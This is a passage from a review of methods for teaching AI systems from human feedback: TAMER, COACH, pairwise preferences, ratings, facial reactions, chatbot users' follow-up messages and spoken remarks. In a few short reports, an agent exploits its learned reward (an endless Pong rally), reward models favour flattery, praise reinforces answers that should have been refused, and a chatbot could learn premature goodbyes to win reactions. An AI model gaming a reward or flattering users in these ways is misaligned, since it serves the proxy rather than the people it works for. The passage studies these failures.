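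People take time to react, and a fast robot may take several more actions before the teacher presses the button. TAMER therefore divides the feedback among recent actions according to how likely each was to have caused it. Knox and colleagues base the weights on how long people take to decide in visual search tasks. Actions in the 0.3 seconds before the feedback get no credit. If their proposed curve starts at 0.3 seconds and the robot acts five times a second, the most recent eligible action gets about 16% of the credit, the one before it 26%, the one before that 21%, and earlier actions the rest.

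The robot then chooses greedily. In reinforcement learning terms, TAMER uses a discount factor of 0, according to UT Austin's project page. An ordinary learner values fetching the cloth because it leads to a wipe worth 10 points. A TAMER robot fetches the cloth only if it predicts that the teacher will respond better to fetching than to wandering. Knox and colleagues justify this by assuming that the teacher has already thought ahead. Someone teaching checkers may see that a move will lose the game and criticise it even though it loses no pieces.

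This short-sightedness protects TAMER from the loops that trapped the reward-maximizing dogs. On the tile before the house, it compares the praise for going in with the silence for stepping back, and goes in. It would do less well with the 16 people who praised any step onto the path. Halfway along, they would reward a step forward and a step back equally, so a greedy dog would have no reason to prefer going forward.

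In Tetris, TAMER cleared about 66 lines per game by its third game, when the four other learning programs in the comparison cleared five at most. Three of those four eventually did far better, and one cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, but only after 3,000 games. Human praise got TAMER to a reasonable level quickly, but after that its teachers' knowledge of the game probably limited it.

### The same step, praised and scolded

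TAMER is designed to learn a fixed relationship between actions and feedback, but Knox and colleagues already suspected that there wasn't one. They argued that teachers praise improvement, and that nobody constantly rewards a high school senior for knowing long division.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal as quickly as possible without crossing some green tiles. The researchers told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, a bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog avoided it but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers looked at the feedback participants gave, on a scale from −50 to 50, for the first step of that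 detour.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Median feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +24 |
| Alright | −23.5 |
| Good | −18 |

The step was identical in all three cases, and only what the teacher had seen the dog do before differed. The difference between the bad dog and each of the other two was statistically significant, but the difference between the alright dog and the good dog was not.

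This is a problem for any learner that expects an action to have a fixed score. An action-signaling learner that had been a bad dog would take the +24 as evidence that the teacher wanted the detour. A TAMER dog would raise its prediction for the detour, then have to lower it again once the teacher started to expect more. If the sign of the feedback for an action can change like this, positive feedback alone doesn't show that the teacher considers the action good.

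MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is closer to the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual choice. If three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 for a dog that nearly always takes the worst route and about −1 for a dog that nearly always takes the best. The advantage of a good action also shrinks as it becomes the learner's usual choice, which would explain why teachers praise less over time.

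Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), relies on this. Many reinforcement learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another that estimates their advantage. COACH lets the teacher replace the second part. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, then after action a in state s and feedback f, COACH changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

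Here α sets the size of the changes to θ, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for the learner trying unlikely actions less often.

Suppose the kitchen robot has one adjustable number, θ, and fetches the cloth with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, it fetches half the time, and the advantage of fetching is about 0.8, as in the earlier calculation with crumbs. With α = 1, if the robot fetches and the teacher gives +0.8, θ rises by 0.4 and the probability rises to about 0.6. Once the robot fetches 99% of the time, the same praise would raise θ by only 0.008. So a teacher who keeps praising out of habit does little harm, whereas the same habit kept the reward-maximizing dogs out of the house.

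MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH settles on a policy that no small change would improve, provided the teacher's feedback equals the advantage. Giving such feedback requires the teacher to know how the learner usually behaves. The experiment with the steadily improving dog is encouraging because participants' ratings of how good the dog was correlated closely with its real ability, at about 0.95 on average. Their ratings of how much it had improved were much less accurate, with a correlation of about 0.44.

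But people's feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. When an alright dog takes its usual detour, the advantage is about zero because the dog is doing no better or worse than usual, yet the median teacher gave −23.5. These teachers may have been comparing the dog with how they wanted it to behave, or lost patience after seeing the same mistake three times. COACH would still improve the dog's behaviour, since blame makes the detour less likely. It would have more trouble with teachers who praise every step along the path. Equal praise for forward and backward steps cancels out on average, so which habit the dog forms depends on chance.

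The difference between the algorithms mattered in a test on a real robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller. COACH learned all five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three but failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts.

The researchers also constructed a case in which TAMER reliably unlearns what it knows. The trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. For example, if the robot had predicted a reward of 8 for staying and 5 for moving, a reward of 1 would be less than it expected. Correcting half the error would lower its prediction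 for staying to 4.5, below its prediction for moving. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The demonstration is convincing about this mechanism, but less so as a general comparison of the two methods, because the only trainer had helped to design COACH and used the teaching strategies it was built for.

### Praise for what the robot is about to do

Both algorithms assume that feedback is about something the learner has already done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) found that people teaching a simulated robot also use the reward signal to guide and encourage it. In a kitchen task that Knox and colleagues describe, people could attach a reward to a particular object. When the robot faced an empty bowl or tray on a shelf, 15 of 18 people rewarded the object, although the robot had never touched it. They were apparently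 telling the robot what to do next.

TAMER and COACH would both credit this reward to whatever the robot had just done. Sometimes that is harmless, for instance if it had just turned towards the bowl. It matters more in an example from Knox and colleagues, in which a dog stares at a cupcake and its owner shouts "No!" The owner wants to stop the dog eating the cupcake and doesn't mind it looking. A learner that applies feedback only to past behaviour would learn to avoid looking at cupcakes, and might still eat the next one it came across. Encouragement causes a similar error. If a teacher praises a clumsy attempt to keep the robot trying, TAMER predicts more praise for clumsy attempts, and COACH makes them more likely.

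A robot could show what it plans to do, so that people can respond to the plan. Knox and colleagues expected this to help, but had no obvious way to divide credit between past and future actions. They thought other cues from the teacher might provide one.

### Choosing between two clips

A teacher using TAMER or COACH has to watch the learner as it practises. This is manageable for a robot that learns to follow a ball in two minutes, but impractical for a program that needs thousands of hours of play to master a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made human evaluation practical on that scale by requiring much less of it.

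The system shows a person two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. The person says which is better, or that the two are equally good or impossible to compare. From these answers, the system learns a reward function that predicts the person's choices. The agent then practises with the predicted reward, and the person compares new clips of its behaviour. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward function scored the rest.

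The prediction uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the way chess ratings predict who will win a game. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the formula for the person walking around the flowerbed, with two options and β = 1. If two clips have total rewards of 3 and 1, the probability that the person prefers the first is about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward function to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes get even obvious choices wrong. Otherwise, a single mistake on a pair with very different totals could badly distort the reward function.

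On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent did better in one driving game than a similar agent trained on the score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking other cars. In another game, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which there was no reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

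Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to say consistently which clip was better than how good a clip was. Comparisons also avoid part of the problem that the detouring dogs revealed. A teacher may praise a mediocre attempt from a bad dog and scold the same attempt from a good one, but can still tell which of two attempts is better when seeing them side by side.

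The drawback is that comparisons contain no neutral point. Totals of 103 and 101 predict the same choices as totals of 3 and 1, so the answers can't show whether the person thought both clips were excellent or both were terrible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading the raw score of such a reward function as an absolute measure. If every attempt lasts equally long, the missing neutral point doesn't affect what the agent should do. But if a dog can end the day by entering its house, adding 1 to the reward for every step would give it a reason to stay outside. Christiano and colleagues gave all attempts the same length, but they did so to keep early endings from giving the agent a clue about the task.

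Their method combines the two ways of reading feedback. It treats a person's choices as evidence about a hidden reward, then trains the agent to collect as much of the estimated reward as possible. The agent can therefore exploit mistakes in the estimate. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. To address this, they kept collecting comparisons of the agent's current behaviour, much as DAgger keeps collecting corrections in the situations the learner reaches.

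To train a language model, people rank its answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a separate reward model or to adjust the language model directly. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry-type models as pervasive in this work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that their assumptions often fail, including the assumptions that a single score explains all of a person's preferences and that it doesn't matter who is judging. People may also rank an answer higher because it flatters them.

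Differences between judges can change which answer ranks first. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof about preferences that depend on something the learner can't observe. It shows that if the learner sees all pairs equally often, the model ranks answers by their average chance of winning. Suppose two users prefer answer A by 2 points each and a third prefers answer B by 10. A wins about 59% of comparisons and ranks first, although B is better by 6 points in total.

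### Thumbs, scores and when to ask

A comparison leaves out how good something is, and a thumbs up or down leaves out how strongly the person feels. A score from 0 to 10 could supply both, but many researchers have avoided scores because they expect people to use them inconsistently.

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how inconsistently people rate a robot's behaviour. Ninety participants watched 200 short clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half the participants rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Nobody told them that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred. People gave the same good-or-bad rating both times for 76.3% of clips, but exactly the same score for only 25.2%. If scores within 2 points count as the same, agreement rises to 77.7%. Even with that allowance, someone who picked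 scores at random would agree with themselves only about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who chose good or bad at random.

A teacher's neutral point can also drift. For 74 of the 90 people, the average rating shifted by more than half a point out of ten, or the equivalent in thumbs ratings, usually upwards, although the robot had done exactly the same things.

TAMER can't learn from scores without a way to tell which ones count as blame. Subtracting 5 from every score assumes that each teacher's neutral point is in the middle of the scale. Yu and colleagues instead split each teacher's scores into a high group and a low group that are as far apart as possible, and treat these as praise and blame. Scores that clearly belong to one group get more weight. On the real robot, TAMER programs trained this way earned 4.2 points more on average than those trained on thumbs, and 5.1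 more than those trained on scores with 5 subtracted, in a task with possible totals from −50 to 14. The method assumes that the robot behaves well at some times and badly at others. That held here, since half the recorded attempts failed, but if a robot did everything well, the method would still treat some of its scores as blame.

Later studies also suggest that how people are asked for feedback matters. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a method for learning rewards from ratings did almost as well with ratings from eight real people as with simulated ones. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) let people compare whole groups of behaviours instead of pairs. With 21 minutes of feedback, agents trained on group comparisons earned an average reward of 1043, compared with 648 for pairs, and the group method did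 better in seven of ten sessions.

The timing of feedback matters too. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people share a virtual space with a moving robot. Some gave feedback whenever they chose, and others when the system asked. Volunteered feedback was a better guide than requested feedback to how safe people later said they had felt.

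## Attitudes: learning from faces, voices and unprompted reactions

Even volunteered feedback is deliberate, but people also smile, wince and groan without meaning to teach anyone, and these reactions reveal their attitudes. Toddlers can learn from such reactions before most of them have a word for wanting something. Experiments with toddlers show how much a learner has to work out before a reaction is useful.

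### Broccoli and crackers

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested whether young children can tell what another person wants from their face and voice. Each child tried a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods and reacted to one with pleasure ("Mmm!") and to the other with disgust ("Eww!"). For about half the children she liked the crackers, as most of them did, and for the rest she liked the broccoli. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked for some, without indicating which food she meant, so the children had to rely on her earlier reactions.

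| Age | Gave her the food she liked, when she liked crackers | Gave her the food she liked, when she liked broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 72% | 13% |
| 18 months | 76% | 69% |

The 14-month-olds gave the experimenter the food they liked themselves, while most of the 18-month-olds gave her the food she liked. This ability seems to be new at 18 months, because when the experimenter liked broccoli, the younger half of the 18-month-olds chose wrongly 50% of the time and the older half only 8%.

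These percentages leave out children who gave her nothing (30% of the older group and 68% of the younger one). The 13% in the table is one child out of eight. The 14-month-olds were more likely to give nothing when she liked broccoli, and Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that her unusual taste may have perturbed some of them.

Repacholi and Gopnik doubt that the older children simply wanted to see the happy face again, because the children found the disgusted face more interesting and often laughed at it. A few of the 18-month-olds also offered the experimenter food and then pulled it back, but only when they and she both liked it. They apparently knew what she wanted and didn't want to share it.

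Even so, the children may not have understood that one food can be good for one person and bad for another. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* points out that they needed only to learn that this person and broccoli go together. According to Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007), a learner needs a truly subjective idea of desire only when two people want incompatible things. If one person wants the cat to eat the cracker and another wants it to eat the broccoli instead, a learner who thinks desires track what is good would have to conclude that feeding the cat the cracker is both good and not good. A robot that serves dinner could manage with a list of who goes with which food, but it would need more than a list to set the temperature of a shared living room, where people may want different temperatures.

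Younger infants can already track individual people's preferences in some form. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, 13-month-olds repeatedly watched an actor choose one object over another. They then expected the actor to prefer the same object in a new colour, but had no expectation about what a different person would prefer. The experiment measured where infants looked rather than how they acted, so they may be able to follow someone's preferences before they can act on them.

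### What the reaction is about

An adult who tastes broccoli and says "Eww!" may be expressing a personal taste or warning others that the broccoli is bad. In *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, Egyed, Király and Gergely (2013) found that 18-month-olds interpret this kind of reaction differently depending on whether the adult addresses them with ostensive signals, cues such as eye contact that show a message is meant for them. When the adult did so, the infants treated the reaction as information about the object and expected other people to share the attitude. Otherwise, they treated it as the adult's own attitude and didn't expect others to share it.

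An unprompted reaction therefore shows the learner only what one person likes, whereas a reaction meant as a lesson can show what people in general think. The theory behind the experiment, natural pedagogy, is still disputed. Infants also follow the gaze of an adult who hasn't made eye contact, provided the adult does something attention-grabbing, such as shivering.

A person may also be reacting to something other than the object in front of them. In Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007), one-year-olds saw an adult look at an object and react with excitement. The infants took the excitement to be about the object if it was new to the adult, but looked around the room for another possible cause if the adult already knew it.

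Suppose the kitchen robot puts broccoli on a plate and the teacher grimaces. The grimace could look the same whatever caused it, but the right response depends on the cause. The robot should throw the broccoli away if it has gone off, but serve it to somebody else if the teacher just dislikes broccoli. If the robot picked up the broccoli with the gripper that held the floor cloth, it should wash the gripper. If the teacher has just read an unpleasant message on their phone, the robot should carry on.

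Expressions can be ambiguous too. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Some expressions last less than half a second. A reaction may also come well after an event, or before it if the person sees it coming.

### An agent that sees only a face

Early systems made these problems easier by asking people to teach with their facial expressions. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, built an agent for a simplified version of choosing a prosthetic hand's grip. The agent picked a grip for an object on a screen, then moved forward to grasp it. If the user thought the grip was wrong, they pressed a button that deducted 5 points and sent the agent back to the start.

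An ordinary learner in this task was told the current object and grip, but the face-valuing agent was given only the positions of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. From the button presses, it learned which expressions tended to come before a penalty. It then switched from grip to grip until the user's face showed approval.

When every round brought a new object, the user pressed the button about 137 times over 15 rounds with the face-valuing agent and about 624 times with the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent had to find the right grip for each new object from scratch, but a pleased face looks the same whatever the object. When there were only two grips to choose from, the ordinary agent did better because it could learn the right answers quickly.

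The face-valuing agent never learned which grip suits which object, so it would have no basis for choosing one if the user looked away. All the results came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had told to use simple, repeatable expressions, so those expressions were more like button presses than unprompted reactions.

Cui and colleagues describe two other early systems that connected faces to TAMER, the algorithm that learns to predict a teacher's feedback. Arakawa and colleagues used existing software to recognize emotions and converted each emotion into feedback by a fixed rule. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues trained a neural network to read the trainer's expressions as positive or negative. In both cases, the trainers knew they were supposed to teach with their faces.

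### From a reaction to a goal

To get reactions from people who weren't trying to teach, Cui and colleagues had 17 participants watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, which gave them a reason to care. The researchers told them only that they were recording their reactions for research. The taxi followed routes fixed in advance and often did badly.

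The researchers first checked whether the recordings contained enough information to be useful. Six of them watched the videos alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and tried to rank the three objects from best to worst. They scored each ranking from −1 to 1 according to how many of the three pairs of objects were in the right order, so getting one pair wrong gives (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Random guesses average 0. Reading the faces was hard even for people. Five of the six did better than 0, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin, with an average of 0.57.

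In the automatic version, software measures head position and facial muscle activity in each frame of video. The system then matches these measurements to events in the game. For each event, it uses a stretch of video that starts before the event and ends after it, to capture both anticipation and late reactions. Its output therefore always comes after a short delay.

Next, a neural network learns to predict from each stretch of video whether the taxi has just received +6, −1 or −5. Cui and colleagues call the result a reaction mapping. The video shows only the person, not the game, so in principle the same mapping can work for other tasks.

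In the last step, the learner uses the mapping to work out an unknown goal. It knows that the three objects are worth +6, −1 and −5, but not which is worth what. There are six ways to match the values to the objects, and each starts with a probability of 1/6. After each event, the learner multiplies the probability of each match by the probability that the mapping gives to the reward the event would have under that match.

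Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, and from the face of the person watching, the mapping gives probabilities of 0.6 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.1 for −5. The taxi then hits a parked car, and the mapping gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The correct assignment, which is +6 for the passenger, −5 for the car and −1 for a roadblock, gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The weights of all six assignments add up to 0.74, so its probability rises from 0.17 to about 0.41. The next most likely assignment, which swaps the values for the car and the roadblock, gets about 0.24. The two reactions together already favour the correct assignment, although neither was clear on its own.

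Cui and colleagues tested the mapping on recordings they had set aside, and it ranked the objects significantly better than chance. They then tried it live with ten new people, while the taxi updated its estimate of the rewards and changed its behaviour as it went. The taxi did better than a randomly acting one with nine of the ten people. With seven, it ended up assigning the highest probability to a goal that leads to the best behaviour.

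The researchers also tested the mapping on a real robot that was supposed to put only aluminium cans in a recycling bin. They averaged the mapping's outputs over each attempt and then over the people who watched. The resulting ranking of eight attempts scored 0.70 on the same scale from −1 to 1. The network had never seen people react to this task, so this is good evidence that some of what it learned about faces carries over.

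The experiment avoided several of the difficulties in the broccoli example. Participants sat in an isolated room with nothing else to react to. All had the same financial interest in the task, so the learner didn't have to separate one person's taste from everyone else's. The researchers also knew from the payments which events were good or bad for the participant, and the network needed those labels to learn what a pleased face looks like. Cui and colleagues add that in ordinary life people attend to their own tasks, and that their reactions change with their expectations, much as teachers scold a good dog for behavior they would praise in a bad one.

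### What users write next

Most chatbots don't have access to the user's face, but they can learn from the user's next message. A user who rephrases a question was probably unhappy with the first answer, even if they never say so. Such conversations are the largest source of unprompted reactions because companies have so many of them.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user repeated a request and indicated what should change. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were of this kind. Only 1.25% of all messages expressed praise or satisfaction, but users who are happy with an answer have little reason to write again, so the lack of a reply may often indicate satisfaction.

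To learn from these messages, Jin and colleagues had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrite each unsatisfactory answer based on what the user wrote next. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. An AI judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers to the same requests from real users. It preferred the model's answers 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterwards.

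Much of that gain didn't depend on what users wrote. When the model trained on new answers it had written without seeing the users' feedback, it reached 46.3%. The method also relied on a separate reward model to discard bad rewrites, and without this filter the model gained only 2.5 points. Jin and colleagues found many low-quality requests in the conversations, along with harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests.

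Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, get by without rewrites or a reward model. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can often see what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's reply. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers in a full sentence, and the user complains. The method then shows the model the original question together with the complaint, and checks how likely each word of its old answer is now:

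A(word) = log [ P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation) ]

A, the word's advantage, is positive if the next message makes the word more likely and negative if it makes the word less likely. Suppose the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the probability of continuing with a comma drops from 0.6 to 0.06. With natural logarithms, the advantage is about +0.18 for "YES" and −2.3 for the comma. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to begin with "YES" and much less likely to continue after it.

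This method uses the model's interpretation of the conversation to identify which words the user objected to. EMPATHIC, by contrast, has to assume that people react to whatever happened within a certain stretch of time. If the next message has nothing to do with the answer, it should barely change the probabilities, and Kleine Buening and colleagues report that the method is robust to such messages. But if the model misinterprets a complaint, it will learn the wrong thing from it.

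They trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and improved slightly at following precise instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding questions.

### One user's taste or a better answer

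When a user writes "shorter, please," the answer may have been too long for anyone or only for that user. The adult's "Eww!" is ambiguous in the same way. Among 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred long, informative ones. A model that learned from such complaints to shorten all its answers would please the first group and annoy the second. Jin and colleagues therefore give the model a summary of each user's preferences, based on that user's earlier conversations. With this summary, the judge preferred the trained model's answers on personal fit 62.5% of the time, up from 54.6%, though the model's score for following instructions fell by a point.

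Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, separate the lessons within a single message. A user might correct a fact, point out that the answer exceeds the length limit, suggest a kitchen analogy and ask for an unrelated poem. For each part, their system checks whether every fully valid answer to the original request must meet it. If so, as with the correction and the length limit, the model should change its default behaviour. If only some valid answers would meet it, as with the kitchen analogy, a separate component learns when such a refinement is appropriate. The model learns nothing about the original task from the request for a poem.

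The infants in the experiment by Egyed and colleagues seemed to make a similar choice about how far to generalize, based on whether the adult had addressed them. Li, Pan and colleagues base the choice on the task instead. They report strong results on two benchmarks, but their method depends on the language model sorting each part correctly.

### Praise for bad answers

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more sceptical of learning from conversations. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to do the same. The model agreed with the human labels only 55% of the time when deciding whether each message contained praise, a complaint or neither.

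Correct labels wouldn't solve the whole problem. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found examples of users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused and encouraging it to go further. A system that reinforces whatever users praise would reinforce these answers too.

They therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o-mini used the complaints to write better answers, and they trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on these answers. For comparison, they also trained the models on answers that GPT-4o-mini had written from the original request alone. On a set of short questions, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 out of 10 when trained with complaints from WildChat and 6.38 when trained on the request-only answers. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, training with complaints gave it a lower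 score, 23.4 compared with 28.0, and it had scored 26.0 before any training. Mistral-7B also scored lower on WildBench with complaints, 31.8 compared with 51.7, though that was still far better than before training.

One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that complaints often reveal wishes the user hadn't stated. A model that trains on the improved answers learns to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with vague questions but hurts when the user has already said exactly what they want. This doesn't directly contradict the gains Kleine Buening and colleagues found, because they used newer models, a different training method and different tests. But it suggests that a complaint is most useful when the original request was unclear.

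Some reactions don't appear in the text. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 people as they read chatbot answers, and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. A reward model predicted their preferences with 55% accuracy from the text alone, and with 64% accuracy when the mouse and eye data were added. People may not realize they are giving these signals. Cui and colleagues had already warned that someone could record people's reactions without consent and use them to make advertising or political messages more persuasive.

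An AI can learn the wrong thing even from a reaction with an obvious meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts how likely users are to give a chatbot's answer a "love" reaction. When a user expressed thanks, the model gave a low score to "No worries, take care!" and a high score to an answer that wished the user a blessed day full of joy and love. When a user said hello, it gave a higher score to an answer that said it had been nice chatting with them. People probably send more hearts when a pleasant conversation is ending, so answers that sound like a goodbye get high scores even at the start. A chatbot trained to get these reactions could learn to say goodbye at the beginning of a conversation.

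## Language: instructions, judgements and explanations

A heart on a chatbot's answer shows that the user liked something about it, but not what. The user can explain that in words. The robot that watched someone walk around a flowerbed couldn't have learned whether the person was sparing the flowers or enjoying the shade, however many trips it watched. If the person says "I go that way for the shade", the robot learns the reason and can predict what they would do in a garden with flowers and no shade, even if neither of them has ever been in one.

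To learn this from the sentence, the robot has to connect "that way" and "shade" to things it can detect, which researchers call grounding. It also has to work out what the remark implies about its own behaviour, because the person hasn't told it to do anything.

### From a remark to a goal

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied how people teach when they can say whatever they like. In their online game, one player steered a robot around a level with 20 coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other player, the teacher, could see what the shapes were worth. A shape's colour determined whether it was worth collecting, and its form (circle, square or triangle) determined how many points it added or subtracted. The robot had eight seconds to collect shapes, and then the teacher could send chat messages before the next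 level.

The researchers recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten levels each. Teachers commented on what the learner had just done in 63% of the levels played, described the shapes in 34%, and named something the learner should have done instead in 6%. Some levels contained more than one kind of feedback. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move on to praise as the learner improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, teachers went back to describing the shapes. They rarely named a better action, probably because explaining the best route is harder than saying which shapes are valuable.

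Sumers and colleagues then built artificial learners for the same game. Their basic method splits each remark into a sentiment (a number for how positive the remark is) and a target (what the remark is about).

| Remark | Target | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | The shapes the learner just collected | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" | The shapes in a corner it didn't visit | +17 |
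| "I think Yellow is bad" | The colour yellow, wherever it appears | −16 |

The learner assumes that the teacher gives each feature, such as a colour, a fixed weight, and that the sentiment of a remark reflects the weights of the features in its target:

sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

Each w is the unknown weight of a feature, and each f is that feature's share of the target. The learner looks for weights that explain what the teacher has said, much as inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains what someone has done. It uses Bayesian linear regression, starting with an estimate of each weight and revising all of them after every remark. The researchers set each starting estimate to 0 with a variance of 25, and the noise variance to 0.5.

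Suppose there are only two weights to learn, one for yellow and one for blue. The robot collects one yellow shape and one blue shape, and the teacher writes "not a good move", which has a sentiment of −10. Each colour makes up half the target, so the estimates for both fall to about −9.6. The robot is now fairly sure that the two are bad on average, but it is still unsure about each one, because either could have caused the bad score.

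Now the teacher adds "blue is good", with a sentiment of +13. The estimate for blue rises to about +12, and the estimate for yellow falls to about −30 because yellow is the only remaining explanation for the teacher's earlier complaint. The robot has learned to avoid yellow shapes, although the teacher never mentioned yellow and the robot hasn't collected anything since the complaint.

### Reading more than the words say

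Sumers and colleagues call the basic learner "literal" because it takes remarks at face value. It measures sentiment with existing software based on a list of emotionally loaded words, and spots colours, shapes and corners with simple search patterns. A second, "pragmatic" learner adds two rules about what people leave unsaid. It treats remarks with neutral sentiment, such as "pink circles" or "top left", as positive, with a sentiment of +15. It also lowers its estimates for features the teacher didn't mention, on the assumption that a teacher would mention whatever was worth collecting.

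The third learner, a small neural network, had no such rules. The researchers trained it on the recorded games to predict the weights directly from the teacher's words and the robot's behaviour. They created more training episodes from the original 388 by swapping colours and shapes, so that the network couldn't memorize which ones were valuable.

Another 148 people each taught one of the three learners live. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten levels.

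| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner beat the literal learner by a statistically significant margin and came close to the human learners, even though the humans could see their score after each level and the programs couldn't. The two added rules suited this game, in which teachers often named the best shapes without saying they were good, but the rules could easily fail elsewhere. Someone who points at a kettle and says "hot water" is probably giving a warning, and a kitchen robot that took it as praise might reach for the kettle. The second rule also applies after criticism, so "yellow is bad" lowers the estimates for pink and blue too.

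The neural network handled praise, blame and typical descriptions well, but it often failed when a teacher described something as bad. Teachers in the recordings rarely did this, so the network had few examples to learn from. For the literal learner, "pink is good" and "pink is bad" differ only in the sign of a number, but the network had to learn the effect of "bad" from data.

Sumers and colleagues also tested the learners on 100 new levels, using only one kind of remark at a time. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 with descriptions, 50.4 with comments on past behaviour and 31.7 with remarks about better actions. This fits the idea that naming a feature helps a learner in situations it hasn't met. With a comment on past behaviour, the learner has to spread the praise or blame over everything the robot collected. "Top left would have been better" refers to a corner that will have different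 shapes in it on the next level.

### Saying what to do or saying what matters

An instruction can be better than a description when the teacher knows exactly what situation the learner is in. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each is more useful. They imagine a guide helping a tourist pick mushrooms, either by giving an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or by describing a feature, such as "blue ones are worth −2". The tourist can follow the instruction only where that mushroom grows, and otherwise has to pick at random.

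How far ahead the guide has to think depends on how many patches the tourist will visit alone. Sumers and colleagues call this number the horizon, H. The usefulness of a remark is

U = (1/H) × reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

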